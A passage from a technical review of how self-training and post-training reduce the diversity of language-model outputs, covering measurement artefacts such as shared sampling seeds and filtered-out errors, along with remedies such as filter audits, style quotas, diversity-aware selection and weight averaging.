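Variance may also be the wrong measure. Shi and colleagues found that generated images gathered into many small clusters while their overall range stayed about the same. The image models increasingly copied their training pictures, and this copying was much more closely related to a measure of how tightly those pictures clustered than to their variance. A language model could similarly settle on five very different stock answers, so that the variance of its answers stayed high while a user kept seeing the same five.

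The models of selection assume a single, fixed reward or target for all outputs. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, each prompt has its own set of good responses, and the developer may change the judge or the filters between rounds. People also write many of the prompts, which adds variety from outside the model in every round, but that variety doesn't necessarily carry over to the responses. When Nakamura and colleagues' smaller model continued 64-token openings from real documents, the diversity of its text fell by 20% in three rounds, twice as much as when it wrote without an opening.

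## How much of the measured loss is error removal or measurement artefact

Wrong answers add to a diversity score, so removing them can lower the score without removing anything useful. Suppose a model writes sixteen responses to the theatre problem. Five solve it correctly with equations, five solve it correctly with the all-adults method, and six are each wrong in a different way. If two responses count as the same only when they use the same correct method, 83% of all pairs differ. After a filter removes the six wrong responses, only 56% of pairs differ, even though both correct methods remain in equal numbers.

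### Narrowing among correct answers

Karouzos and colleagues separated these effects in Olmo 3 models with 7 billion parameters. They sampled 16 responses per prompt on six tasks with checkable answers, then computed embedding distance for all the responses (Dₐ) and for the correct ones only (D꜀). The share of the loss that remains among correct responses is

(D꜀ before − D꜀ after) / (Dₐ before − Dₐ after).

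The table compares the base model with Instruct, the version trained to answer directly. IFEval tests whether responses follow checkable instructions about format, MBPP consists of short Python problems, and HumanEval is the set of 164 programming problems described earlier.

| Task | All responses | Correct responses | Share remaining, from these scores | Share remaining, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
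| IFEval | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% | 83% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 65% | 57–64% (all maths) |
| MATH, algebra | 0.146 to 0.057 | 0.119 to 0.057 | 70% | 57–64% (all maths) |
| MATH, geometry | 0.198 to 0.101 | 0.145 to 0.087 | 60% | 57–64% (all maths) |
| MBPP | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% | 38% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% | Under 10% |

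On IFEval and in mathematics, most of the diversity loss remains after excluding wrong answers. On HumanEval, nearly all of the loss comes from having fewer failed programs. The MBPP result is unclear because the reported 38% is much lower than the 62% that the scores imply. The scores for Think, the reasoning version, give a similar figure of 65%.

The HumanEval result may rest on few problems. Karouzos and colleagues could measure diversity among correct responses only where a model produced at least two, and the base model rarely solved these problems. They give its accuracy as 1.6% in one table and 18% in another. The same rule affects the other tasks, because the base model's score covers only problems it could already solve, while the trained models' scores include harder ones. Easy problems tend to lose the most diversity, so the comparison probably understates the narrowing.

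The base model's correct answers were already fairly similar. On GSM8K they had a Vendi score of 1.7, and most of the trained models' scores on the checkable tasks were between 1.3 and 1.6. For programs, Karouzos and colleagues also compared syntax trees, which represent a program's structure. Among correct MBPP programs, the average structural difference fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.69 in Instruct and 0.59 in Think. On HumanEval, the difference hardly changed in Instruct and fell from 0.59 to 0.53 in Think.

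These models went through a full post-training pipeline, which differs from repeated rejection sampling. The next table shows how much of the base model's embedding distance each stage removed or restored, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training (DPO) | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
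| RL-Zero | – | – | −7% | 93% |

Think's large initial loss of diversity came from distillation, since it was fine-tuned on about 2.3 million examples written by two other models. Instruct started from that fine-tuned model and recovered some diversity when it trained on data from more sources.

The RL-Zero models are the closest to self-training, because they learned only from rewards for their own attempts. They kept 93% of the original diversity on average, but their accuracy on GSM8K also changed little, ranging from 50% to 61% compared with 56% for the base model. The direct evidence that self-training reduces the diversity of correct answers therefore comes from the rejection-sampling experiments, such as that of Wu and colleagues.

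### The effect on majority voting

On GSM8K, majority voting over 16 responses raised Think's accuracy from 93.0% to 93.4% and the base model's from 56.0% to 80.4%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's smaller gain to its nearly identical correct answers, which add no independent information.

But much of the difference comes from the starting accuracy. A model that is right 93% of the time can gain at most 7 points. Even after voting, the base model was 13 points behind Think, so the less diverse model is the better choice for a user who cares only about accuracy. The earlier comparison of two models that each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems is better evidence of a loss, because both had about the same room to improve.

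Results on HumanEval also suggest that reduced diversity can hurt performance. With one attempt, Think solved 87.7% of the problems and Instruct solved 81.2%, but with 16 attempts, Think solved 95.7% and Instruct solved 98.2%. Instruct's correct programs were slightly more varied in structure, which may have helped. However, Think was more diverse by embedding distance over all responses, so someone using that measure would have expected the opposite result.

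Voting can also lower accuracy, as it did for every model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. When a model's most frequent answer is a misconception, voting is more likely to return it than a single sample is. The base model's accuracy fell too, so narrowing is not the only cause.

### Variety within one answer

A model may put into one response what it used to spread over several. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) compared Llama 2 with its chat version on questions with several defensible answers, such as who is the greatest woman in history. On 434 contested questions, the average overlap in vocabulary between responses to the same question rose from 0.17 to 0.36. But the average response grew from 37 words to 412, which probably explains part of the rise.

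One test of whether the chat version left out anything useful used five base-model responses to each of 50 open-ended questions. GPT-4 rated how helpful each response was and how fully the chat version's response covered its content. The base responses that the chat version covered least tended to be unhelpful. On the contested questions, the base model usually answered yes or no, while the chat version more often presented both sides. The chat version's responses were more alike, but each contained more points of view.

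This evidence depends on GPT-4's helpfulness ratings. If GPT-4 favours familiar text, it could give an unusual but useful answer a low rating, and the answer's absence from the chat version would then look harmless. Merging several views into one response also works better for a list of arguments about a tax than for a short story, which cannot easily have five plots. In a filtered training set, a strict length limit would remove the long responses that combine several views.

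### More usable answers, more repetition

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that diversity has little practical value unless the responses are good enough to use. They wrote 108 programming prompts that specify the input but leave the task open, and sampled 32 programs for each. A program counted as valid if it ran on every test input without errors and returned a result. Two valid programs counted as the same if they returned identical results, even if their code looked different.

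Models with preference training produced more valid programs than models with supervised fine-tuning alone, and they scored higher on this "effective" diversity. But a larger share of their valid programs were repeats. For example, one model might write ten valid programs, eight of them different, while another writes 28, 14 of them different. The second model repeats itself more but gives the user six more different programs to choose from.

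The relevant comparison depends on how the programs are used. Someone looking for ideas benefits from the larger total. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the filter has already discarded the failures, so repetition among the valid programs determines what the next model learns.

The share of distinct programs, like the share of distinct equations, tends to fall as a set grows. If a model chooses at random among ten equally likely programs, five samples contain 4.1 distinct programs on average, or 82%. Twenty samples from the same model contain 8.8, or 44%. Comparing pairs avoids this problem, because two random samples differ 90% of the time however many samples are drawn.

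Shypula and colleagues use pairs for this reason, but their formula for programs also counts a valid program and an invalid one as different, so errors can still raise the score. If 16 of 32 programs are valid and those 16 are identical, the score is 0.52.

For stories, the diversity measure multiplies the difference between two responses by the quality of each, which a judge rates from 0 to 1. A large improvement in quality can therefore hide a large loss of variety. If quality rises from 0.3 to 0.8 while the difference between stories halves from 0.8 to 0.4, the score rises from 0.07 to 0.26. Models with preference training scored higher on this measure, even though their stories were less varied before the adjustment for quality. This supports the claim that users get more good stories that differ somewhat, but it doesn't mean that the good stories have become more varied.

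### One random seed for every response

Liu and Han (2026) found in *Break Step* that reusing one random seed can cause a collapse in wording within three rounds. The seed is the starting value from which a program generates the random numbers for sampling, so this rapid loss of diversity does not come from filters or from what the model has learned.

One study ran self-training on open models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. In each round, a model continued 4,200 openings of Wikipedia paragraphs, a filter selected 2,100 of the continuations, and a fresh copy of the original model trained on them. The filter required a text to have at least 20 words, at least 45% of its two-word sequences to be distinct, and no word to make up more than 20% of it. Developers stack length and repetition rules like these.

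The cause was the way vLLM, a program for running language models, uses seeds. At each position in a response, it assigns a random number q to every token and chooses the token with the largest ratio of probability to q. If a whole batch shares one seed, every response gets the same random numbers at the same position. A token with a very small q will then appear at that position in many unrelated texts. Training on these texts makes the token more probable, and reusing the seed gives it the same advantage in the next round.

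If a token has probability p and its random number is x, it wins with probability

w = exp(−x(1 − p)/p),

averaged over the random numbers of the other tokens. With p = 0.1 and x = 0.05, it appears in about 64% of responses instead of 10%. If training then moves p halfway to that figure, to 0.37, the same x makes the token appear in 92% of responses in the next round. With a new random number each time, the gains and losses cancel out on average.

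The table shows the share of four-word sequences that were different, before training and after three rounds.

| Seeds | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|
| One for all responses, reused every round | 0.981 to 0.152 | 0.983 to 0.051 |
| One for all responses, new every round | 0.981 to 0.955 | 0.983 to 0.981 |
| One per response, reused every round | 0.999 to 0.998 | 0.999 to 0.999 |
| One per response, new every round | 0.999 to 0.999 | 0.999 to 1.000 |

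Diversity fell rapidly only when sharing and reuse were combined. Seven models from five families lost diversity this way, but all seven stayed at 0.98 or higher with separate seeds. The filter checked each text separately, so it let through a phrase that eventually appeared in every response from the first StableLM model.

The first StableLM model learned a repetitive habit that began as an artefact of the sampling software. When Liu and Han gave each response its own seed after three rounds of reuse, the model's diversity recovered to 0.82, but the dominant phrase still appeared in 46% of its responses.

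Separate seeds did not guarantee good text. Granite-3.3-2B and two small Qwen models became incoherent within three rounds, even though at least 98% of their four-word sequences were distinct. By the third round, 93% of Granite's samples contained a run of six or more symbols. The Qwen models' output drifted into word lists and switched languages. Enough of this text passed the filter to fill every training set, because incoherent text can still be long and varied.

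A slower loss remained when the researchers used separate seeds. With the first StableLM model, sampled at a temperature of 0.7, the score fell from 0.991 to 0.916 over six rounds. Reusing a shared seed made little difference at this temperature. A shared seed therefore explains a fast collapse under particular settings, but a gradual decline can happen without one.

At least one published study, by Kazdan and colleagues, used a sampling script with this flaw. The script sent 64 identical empty prompts at a time with one seeded configuration. In one dataset they released, three-quarters of the rows are texts that occur 54 to 60 times each. Liu and Han don't claim that the flaw explains the study's results, and it doesn't affect the formula for accumulated data quoted earlier, which is a mathematical result.

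They did not check other reports of collapse. Rejection-sampling experiments that request several responses to one prompt may be less affected, since vLLM varies the seed between responses in a single request. Responses to different prompts could still share phrases.

### Fewer words, used more evenly

Even with sound sampling, two measures can disagree about whether diversity fell. Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on its own output for nine rounds without a quality filter and measured a family of scores called Rényi entropies. If word i makes up a share pᵢ of a text, the entropy of order α is

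H(α) = log₂(Σ pᵢ^α) / (1 − α).

At order 0, Rényi entropy depends only on how many different words occur. Higher orders give more weight to common words. Order 2, called collision entropy, is −log₂ Σ pᵢ², which rises as two randomly chosen words become less likely to be the same.

Suppose one word makes up half of a text and ten others make up 5% each. The text has 11 different words and a collision entropy of 1.9 bits. A text that uses eight different words equally often has a smaller vocabulary but a higher collision entropy, 3 bits.

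GPT-2 changed in a similar way. In samples of 13,000 words, the last model used 24% fewer different words than the first, but its collision entropy was 0.91 bits higher. Much of the rise came from function words; in longer samples, "the" fell from 4.9% of all words to 1.8%.

The table compares the final model with the first. Whether each measure rose or fell depended on the temperature used to generate the training data. All models wrote the measured texts with the same sampling settings. The last column shows how many times higher the final model's perplexity was than the first model's on a novel it had not trained on.

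| Training temperature | Different words | Collision entropy | Perplexity on human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −87% | −0.89 bits | 7.8 times |
| 1.0 | −43% | +0.94 bits | 3.8 times |
| 1.1 | +85% | +4.87 bits | 8.1 times |

The model became worse at predicting human text in all three cases, including the one where both diversity measures rose. At a temperature of 1.0, distinct two- and three-word sequences and self-BLEU barely changed. A developer who monitored only those scores would have missed the smaller vocabulary and the loss of quality.

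The result also depends on how much text is measured. The last model used more distinct words than the first in samples of up to 1,000 words, but fewer in samples of 13,000 words. This helps explain how the vocabulary score in Liu's experiment, which covered stretches of 100 words, could rise during self-training. In Srivastava's runs, the share of distinct words per 100 rose from 75% to 84% while the overall vocabulary shrank by 43%.

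Fine-tuning on human-written text could also reduce the vocabulary and make the most common word less dominant, but in those runs perplexity on human text fell to 60% of its original value. The same change in diversity can therefore occur whether a model improves or gets worse.

### What a convincing measurement needs

Each response needs its own random seed, and the seeds should change every round. Liu and Han found that, before any training, 6% to 9% of samples from five models shared their first three words with another sample when the whole batch used one seed, compared with at most 0.3% when each sample had its own. Researchers can run the same check on existing data by comparing the openings of responses to different prompts.

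Models need the same sampling settings before and after training, including any that the software applies by default. One Qwen model in Srivastava's experiments came with a repetition penalty. When the training data excluded unlikely words, the model's collision entropy rose if the penalty was applied and fell if it was not.

To separate narrowing from the removal of errors, researchers should measure diversity among acceptable responses only, using problems that both models can solve several times. They should also compare equal numbers of responses. If one model gives six correct solutions to a problem and the other gives 15, researchers can draw six at random from the 15, measure their diversity, and average the results over many draws. In mathematics, they should measure diversity in methods as well as wording.

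Quality should be scored separately from diversity, because a single number that combines them can fail. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) recommends checking that text meets a basic quality standard before measuring its semantic diversity. Khoriaty and colleagues instead use a combined score, which multiplies how plausible each response is by how surprising it remains after a model has read the others. Their score fell at every stage of OLMo 2's post-training, as expected. But when they computed it with Qwen2.5-3B, a varied set of incoherent responses scored 0.29, while a varied set of coherent ones scored only 0.19.

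Researchers also need a control run with random selection, as in Mitchell's experiment, to attribute a loss to a filter. Both versions need several repetitions, since most of Liu and Han's results come from a single run per setting. Stories and contested questions have no answer key, so people have to judge the responses without seeing which filter they passed. They should judge unusual responses that the filter rejected as well as the ones it kept.

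## Ways to filter without narrowing the output

The easiest remedies change the filters, because nothing later in the cycle can recover a good response that a filter has discarded. Others change how a developer chooses among the responses that pass, where the training data comes from, or how the model learns from it.

### Finding and loosening biased filters

A developer can look for a biased filter by labeling responses by style or strategy before filtering, logging how many of each kind every filter passes, and having people read a random sample of the discards. For example, if a stack keeps 80 responses in continuous prose and discards 120, and readers find that ten of 30 sampled discards are acceptable, then about 40 of the 120 probably are. If the 80 kept responses are all acceptable too, the stack passes about two-thirds of acceptable prose. The developer can then compare that rate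 with the rate for responses written as numbered steps.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether such audits preserve diversity in self-training. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), which compares the output of different models, uses a lenient filter and logs what it removes. The filter rejects only clear failures, such as refusals, truncated text and leaked system messages, and ignores formatting. It still removed 3.46% of one Gemma model's responses and about 0.9% of those from two newer versions.

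Once an audit has found a biased rule, the developer can loosen it. A second check on the rejects can recover correct answers in unusual notation, which made up much of what the rule-based checker in *TinyV* discarded. The developer can also let a response fail one of the surface rules. In the earlier example with numbered steps and continuous prose, the full stack multiplied the ratio of prose to steps by 0.60 per round. If a response needed to pass only two of the three rules, plus the judge, the factor would be 0.73. After five rounds, prose would make up 4.8% of the output instead of 1.9%.

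This leniency also lets in more bad responses. In the earlier pool, where half the responses were defective, 96% of the kept responses were good when they had to pass all three filters, but only 82% would be good if they had to pass any two. There is little direct evidence, since Costello and colleagues compared strict and lenient filters for just one round and found only a small difference.

### A quota for one style

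A quota fixes the share of each style or strategy in the training set. In the two-style example, the stack reduced 1,000 responses to 549 in numbered steps and 83 in prose. To restore the original 20% share of prose, the developer could keep all 83 prose responses and a random 332 of the numbered-step responses. With exact refitting, prose would then stay at 20% in every round, but the training set would be about a third smaller than without the quota.

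The developer could instead keep all 549 responses written as steps and generate more prose. That requires 137 prose responses to pass the filters. At a pass rate of 41.3%, the developer needs 332 prose samples, 132 more than the first batch contained. This means generating 13% more samples overall if the model writes prose on request, or 66% more if the developer has to draw from the model's usual mix.

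Relaxing the judge for prose would be a poor substitute for the quota. To give both styles the same overall pass rate, the judge would have to accept 99.6% of the prose that reached it, so it would hardly filter prose.

A quota protects only the categories that the developer has named. The filters still choose among prose responses, so they could remove an unusual kind of prose while the total share of prose stays at 20%. If prose responses contain more errors than other styles, a quota based on the raw output would also add weak examples to the training set, so a better target is each style's share of the acceptable responses.

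*STAR-1* (2025), a set of 1,000 examples for safety training, balances its data after strict filtering. A judge scored reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 on three criteria, and only 2,368 examples received the top score on all three. The developers then selected from these to balance eight safety categories and 18 sources. Balancing after filtering can even out topics, but it cannot bring back a style that the judge removed.

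Solati Dehkordi and Lampos tested something close to a style quota, using a reinforcement learning reward instead of a filter. A judge labels the genre, style and tone of several stories written for one prompt, and each story gets a higher reward when its category is closer to an equal share of the stories. With nine stories and three styles, the target is three of each. If seven stories are descriptive, each of them scores 0.33 for style, while a story that is the only one in its style scores 0.67. A story receives this reward only if it reaches a minimum quality.

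On two open models, the method raised diversity scores by more than 9% on average over alternative methods and preserved response quality. It also included extra training on fiction and a reward for varying the names in stories, so the gain doesn't come from the quotas alone.

### Choosing for variety among good responses

DIVE, a method from Qin and colleagues, selects responses for preference training. It pools the current responses with those from all earlier rounds and removes outliers, whose embeddings lie far from the rest. It then starts with a random response and repeatedly adds the one that most increases the diversity of the selection. In preliminary tests, selecting for diversity alone could lower accuracy, which Qin and colleagues attribute to low-quality outliers.

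The table shows results from the most accurate of six rounds, with 50 new samples per problem in each round. The distinct n-gram figures cover only correct solutions.

| Version | GSM8K, distinct n-grams | GSM8K, pass@1 | MATH, distinct n-grams | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.309 | 71.8% | 0.612 | 18.6% | 60.6% |
| Earlier rounds added | 0.348 | 71.6% | 0.635 | 19.0% | 60.6% |
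| Diverse selection | 0.440 | 71.6% | 0.694 | 18.8% | 59.4% |
| Both | 0.448 | 72.2% | 0.692 | 19.4% | 58.6% |

Most of the gain in diversity comes from diverse selection. Adding data from earlier rounds without diverse selection had little effect, and it slightly lowered diversity on MATH with ten samples per problem. The full method maintained accuracy but did not solve more MATH problems within 50 attempts per problem, so the extra variety may be mostly in wording.

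*Diverse Preference Optimization* (DivPO; Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to tasks without a single right answer. Ordinary preference training pairs the highest-reward response with the lowest-reward one. DivPO instead pairs the most unusual of the high-scoring responses with the most typical of the low-scoring ones. The parameter ρ sets how wide both groups are. With ρ = 30%, a response is high-scoring if its reward lies in the top 30% of the range between the lowest and highest rewards for that prompt.

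In one test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct named more than 10% of the people it invented Astrid. The researchers then generated 10,000 people with each trained version and computed the share of first names, cities and occupations that were distinct. This share averaged 9% after ordinary preference training and 54% after DivPO, with nearly the same average reward. Both versions used fresh samples throughout training.

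In another test, the model listed five words for a story with a given title. With ρ = 30%, DivPO produced 74.6% more distinct words than ordinary preference training, but its average reward was 6.4% lower. The original Llama model then wrote a one-paragraph story from each list. The stories based on DivPO's lists contained only 15% more distinct words, and their reward was 2.3% lower.

Selecting for diversity with a lexical score that favours short texts can shorten a model's responses. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) proposes a selection method that controls for length.

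Too much emphasis on diversity can also produce implausible data. Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, generated requests that an AI agent answers by calling software functions. They discarded invalid candidates, then kept those that added most to the collection's diversity. Some requests needed several functions. Varying the inputs of all of them raised diversity but produced too many unrealistic combinations, so they varied the inputs of only one function per request. Scoring a candidate takes more computation as the collection grows. With about 2,000 examples, it took about as much as a model call, and with a larger collection, candidates would need to be scored against a subsample.

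### Alternating between rewards

In a stack, a response has to satisfy every judge. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, analyse a process in which it has to satisfy only one. For each selection, the developer draws one of two rewards at random, using r₁ with probability q and r₂ otherwise, and that reward picks one of several candidates. If there are many candidates and the model reproduces the selected data exactly, each round multiplies the probability of an output x by

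q · e^(r₁(x)) / Z₁ + (1 − q) · e^(r₂(x)) / Z₂,

where Z₁ and Z₂ are the current averages of e^(r₁) and e^(r₂). If the outputs that r₁ favours become rare, Z₁ falls, and r₁ then boosts them more strongly. This feedback can keep either group from disappearing.

The proof depends on several conditions. Each reward must have its own group of high-scoring outputs, the groups must not overlap, and the original model must already produce some of both. Outputs outside the two groups must lose share in every round. Finally, neither reward may score the other's group too highly. If κ₁ limits how much r₁ boosts the second group relative to the first, and κ₂ is the reverse, the long-run share of the first group lies between

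(q − κ₁)/(1 − κ₁) and q/(1 − κ₂).

With q = 0.5 and both κ equal to 0.2, the share stays between 37.5% and 62.5%. If κ₁ is larger than q, the lower limit is zero and the first group may vanish. Two general-purpose judges with similar preferences would probably fail these conditions. A judge that favours terse proofs paired with one that favours detailed explanations would be more likely to meet them.

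Falahati and colleagues tested the method on the earlier task with ten classes of small pictures, measuring variety by the entropy of the classes. Equal shares of all ten would score 2.30. Training with a single reward for one class ended at 0.03, and training with two rewards used equally often ended at 1.10. When the two rewards were split 30:70, the score was only 0.04, far below the 0.61 that a 30:70 mix of two classes would score, so the uneven split gave almost no protection in this experiment. Using five rewards equally often raised the score to 1.69 and improved picture quality. Because the rewards were for particular classes, adding more of them directly favored variety.

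They also retrained GPT-2 with two target lengths for its texts. The further apart the targets were, the more varied the lengths remained. The same approach might preserve two styles of explanation, but they tested only length.

### Earlier rounds, human text and other models

Adding samples from earlier rounds, as Meta did after Llama 2 got worse at rhyming, can slow the narrowing but doesn't stop it if biased selection continues. Fresh human text can also help, but people have to write or collect it, and it made only a slight difference in Guo and colleagues' experiment with stories.

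A developer can also spread the work over several models. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, split a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. In each of ten rounds, they pooled and shuffled the copies' output, divided it equally and trained each copy on its share. They applied no quality filter, and measured how well the models predicted human-written text.

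One model was best over the first two or three rounds, but four models had the best average over all ten. Sixteen models did badly at first because each had little data, but they later improved. The advantage of several models persisted when 10% of each training set was original text. Developers often stop after three to six rounds, so splitting the data could make their models less accurate before it brings any benefit. The study measured prediction error, which can fall without any change in the variety of responses to a prompt.

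Schaffelder and Gatt (2026), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, found that fine-tuning on text from several source models can preserve more diversity than fine-tuning on text from just one. The study covers twelve source models, from about 7 billion parameters to several hundred billion. Because the text comes from other models, this method is distillation rather than pure self-training. It also carries a safety risk. Fine-tuning on either human or synthetic text could remove a model's safeguards, and the models trained on synthetic text tended to write better responses, which could make harmful ones more usable.

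### Changing how the model trains

To keep training from concentrating on a few correct methods, Kruszewski and colleagues, who presented their work at the ICLR 2026 conference, aim at the target described earlier, which contains only correct responses in their original proportions. To move the model towards it, they score a response y by

(p(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1,

up to a maximum of 10. Here p is the target probability, π is the current model's probability, and α is a setting between 0 and 1.

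Suppose the current model writes one correct proof at a quarter of its target probability and another at four times its target probability. With α = 0.25, their scores are 1.83 and −0.65, so training makes the first proof more likely and the second less likely. With α = 0.999, both scores are within 0.002 of zero. A wrong proof scores −1 at both settings, so a high α teaches the model to avoid errors but does little to even out the probabilities of correct proofs.

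Kruszewski and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 theorems in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and tested it on 200 others. With α = 0.25, their method had the highest pass@256 of those compared, and the trained model failed on only three problems that the original could solve. With α near 1, the method matched standard reinforcement learning on pass@1 but failed on more of the hard problems. It needs no extra samples, but training is unstable at low α without the cap on scores. The evidence comes mainly from one model and one task.

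The target preserves proportions only among responses that pass the check. If the check were the biased stack from the two-style example, the target would contain 13.1% prose, and a perfectly trained model would reproduce that share. This method therefore complements an audit of the filters but cannot replace one.

Training on rejected responses can also slow narrowing, but Xiong and colleagues found that including prompts whose sampled responses were all wrong could significantly hurt performance. When they dropped these prompts and those whose responses were all right, the average score of a simple reinforcement learning method rose from 53.9% to 56.4% for the Qwen model and from 24.2% to 28.5% for the LLaMA model.

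*Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Entrocraft, a method that keeps a model's entropy within a chosen range by rejecting some of its responses during training. When entropy falls too low, it temporarily drops the responses with above-average rewards and trains the model only to avoid the others. When entropy rises too high, it does the reverse. On problems from the 2025 AIME competition, pass@32 was 50% higher than with the baseline. Training took similar or less compute because fewer responses entered each update. Entropy can also rise through random wording, so this method does not target any particular style or strategy.

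A developer can also recover variety after training by averaging the parameters of an early and a late version of the model. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models for ten epochs on a set of maths solutions. Pass@1 kept rising, but pass@32 peaked early. An equal average of the version after the first epoch and a later version generally did well on both. With a suitable weighting, the average could beat the last version on pass@1 and the first on pass@k.

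Dang and colleagues explain the gain in terms of how evenly a model's accuracy is spread across problems. Two models can have the same pass@1 of 50%, but one that solves every problem half the time has a pass@4 of 94%, while one that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@4 of 50%. Averaging the parameters raised accuracy and made it more even. Averaging requires storing one extra version of the model but no further training. The tests used ordinary fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, so the method's effect over repeated rounds of rejection sampling is unknown.

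### Why a higher temperature does not bring back a lost style

A developer might hope to skip these measures and sample at a higher temperature. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives the standard formula, in which a temperature T changes the probability q(x) of a token x to

q(x)^(1/T) / Σ q(y)^(1/T),

with the sum running over all possible tokens y. The formula uses only the probabilities that the model already has. It makes them more equal but never changes their order, so it cannot tell a neglected style from an error that is equally unlikely.

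Suppose that after several rounds, the first word of a response has a 98.8% chance of starting numbered steps and a 0.2% chance of starting continuous prose. The remaining 1% is spread equally over 10,000 unsuitable words.

| Temperature | Numbered steps | Continuous prose | Unsuitable words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 49.4% | 0.8% | 49.8% |
| 2 | 9.0% | 0.4% | 90.6% |

Raising the temperature never brings the probability of a prose opening to 1%, because the many unsuitable words gain much more. Cutting off unlikely words would remove most of the errors, but a strict cut-off would also remove the prose opening. A style also depends on many later words, and at a high temperature each of them is another chance for an error.

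In experiments, raising the temperature recovers some variety but not the original distribution. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026), a temperature of about 1.9 matched the entropy of the training data, but the generated text fitted the data less well and was of lower quality. In *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), a model solved the most programming problems in 100 attempts at a temperature of 2.6. Its correct programs still differed less in structure than those of a version fine-tuned for coverage (0.175 compared with 0.264), and no temperature closed that gap. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), which used models to simulate survey respondents, raising the temperature to 1.0, the highest value tested, barely widened the spread of answers that preference training had narrowed.

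Restoring the style requires changing the model or what it is asked to do. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) replaces some layers of a trained model with the same layers from before post-training. This increased diversity and changed quality only slightly, including at a temperature of 1.5.

### Asking for different approaches

A model can often use a method it rarely chooses if a prompt asks for it. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2026) uses this to collect varied training data. The model first lists several approaches to a problem, either as a plain list with estimated probabilities or as the branches of a decision tree. It then writes one solution for each approach, with the approach given as a hidden instruction. The researchers discarded solutions that mentioned the instruction and, in the main version, those that failed the tests.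 They fine-tuned the model on the original problems paired with the remaining solutions.

They tested this on programming problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. The table shows pass@64 after one round of training, on equally hard problems from two other collections.

| Training data | Pass@64 |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.2% |
| 4 ordinary samples per problem | 5.2% |
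| 64 ordinary samples | 6.5% |
| 64 ordinary samples at temperature 1.5 | 7.9% |
| 4 samples from a decision tree | 15.5% |
| 4 samples from a list | 17.5% |
| 4 samples from a list, incorrect ones only | 14.8% |

Four varied samples therefore did better than 64 ordinary ones, with one extra planning call per problem. Even incorrect solutions helped if they used different approaches, so the gain didn't come only from more correct examples. Filtering for correctness still added a few points. Planning before writing may also have made the solutions better organised, which could explain part of the improvement. The experiment had no further rounds, so it doesn't show whether the added variety would last.

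### When uniformity is wanted

Filters should remove some kinds of variation. A program that reads answers needs them all in the same place, and a patient who asks twice about a dose should get the same number. Preserving variation in these cases would make the model worse. Kruszewski and colleagues note a related risk in their own method, which follows the checker less strictly to gain variety. This matters little when the task is to prove theorems but could matter more when the checker enforces rules about behaviour.

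This objection applies to particular features of a response, so a developer can be strict about some and lenient about others. The developer of a maths tutor could require the same answer line every time and still keep solutions that use algebra, case analysis, or trial and error in the training set. In the theatre example, the developer would reformat a correct solution that lacks the "Answer:" line instead of discarding it.

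The right amount of variety also depends on how people will use the model. In Kruszewski and colleagues' experiments, models that drew on a wider range of known results in their proofs tended to be more likely to succeed at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) but less likely to succeed in a single attempt (pass@1). A more varied model is therefore better for a system that can check hundreds of answers but worse for a user who reads only one. Gurung and colleagues measured the largest gains on medium and hard problems, so a developer could concentrate the extra sampling there. For stories and ideas, a small loss in average reward may be worth accepting in exchange for more variety.

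Variety can be useful during training even if the finished model should be fairly uniform. The best schedule tested for Entrocraft kept entropy high at first, then lowered it slightly and steadily.
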